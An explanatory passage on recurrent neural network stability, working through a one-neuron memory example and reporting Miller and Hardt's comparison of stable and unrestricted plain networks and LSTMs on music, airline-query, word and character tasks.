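h_t = tanh(3h_{t−1} + x_t)

The network has resting states near 0.995 and −0.995, so it can hold one bit indefinitely. Each step multiplies a small error by about 0.03 at those states and by 3 at h = 0. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 3^(T−1), or about 10⁴⁷ for 100 steps.

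The stored bit nevertheless survives input errors smaller than about 1.30, even if they occur at every step. A constant input of −u pushes the state down from 0.995, but the state stays positive as long as u is below about 1.30. Because tanh is increasing, no varying sequence of inputs between −u and u can push the state lower than the constant input does.

The neuron can also store new bits reliably. Suppose an input of 5 or −5 writes a bit, and every input can be wrong by up to 1. In the worst case, writing a negative bit changes a state of 1 to tanh(3 − 5 + 1), or about −0.76. The new bit is safe because later errors of up to 1 can make the state positive again only if it starts above −0.53.

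Long memory therefore does not make a network fragile on the inputs it receives. But it rules out contraction, which would force two runs that hold different bits to approach each other under the same inputs. No contracting REN or R2DN can contain this neuron. Certifying the neuron requires a local method, such as tracking an interval around the stored state.

### How much accuracy stability costs

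To measure how much performance networks lose when they are made stable, Miller and Hardt retrained their unstable plain networks and LSTMs, projecting the weights onto the set that meets the stability conditions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. Higher is better for the F1 score, and lower is better for the other measures.

| Task | Plain, unrestricted | Plain, stable | LSTM, unrestricted | LSTM, stable |
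|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling airline queries (F1) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Making the plain networks stable barely hurt their performance. The LSTMs did only slightly worse on music and airline queries but much worse on language. Perplexity rose by 18%, and the stable LSTM was no better than a stable plain network at character-level modeling.

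Requiring stability probably hurts performance on language less than these results suggest. Miller and Hardt chose the training settings for the unrestricted networks and did not retune them for the stable ones. Their conditions for LSTMs are also much stricter than contraction requires, and the unrestricted language models behaved stably on the data. Neither Revay and colleagues nor Barbara and colleagues tested their more flexible parameterisations on language, where the performance loss was largest.

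Miller and Hardt prove that stable networks cannot remember for long, even though these networks lose little on the other tasks. They infer that when stable and unstable networks perform equally well, either the task needs no long memory or the unstable network lacks it too. In their tests on words and music, extra context helped unrestricted networks less and less as the context grew. Instability did help on short musical sequences, where the best networks could enlarge a difference between states by a factor of about 3.5 in one step. On longer sequences this factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared.

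In later studies, the effect of enforcing stability also depends on the task. It did not reduce accuracy in De Carli and colleagues' model of an industrial oven. *Constraint Breeds Generalization* (2025) found that forgetting can even be necessary for training recurrent spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The networks learned when the leak parameter was 0.5, but training failed at 1.0, where the forced decay was weakest. Stability therefore seems to do little harm, or even to help, when useful information is recent. It does more harm when the task depends on inputs that stability forces the network to forget.
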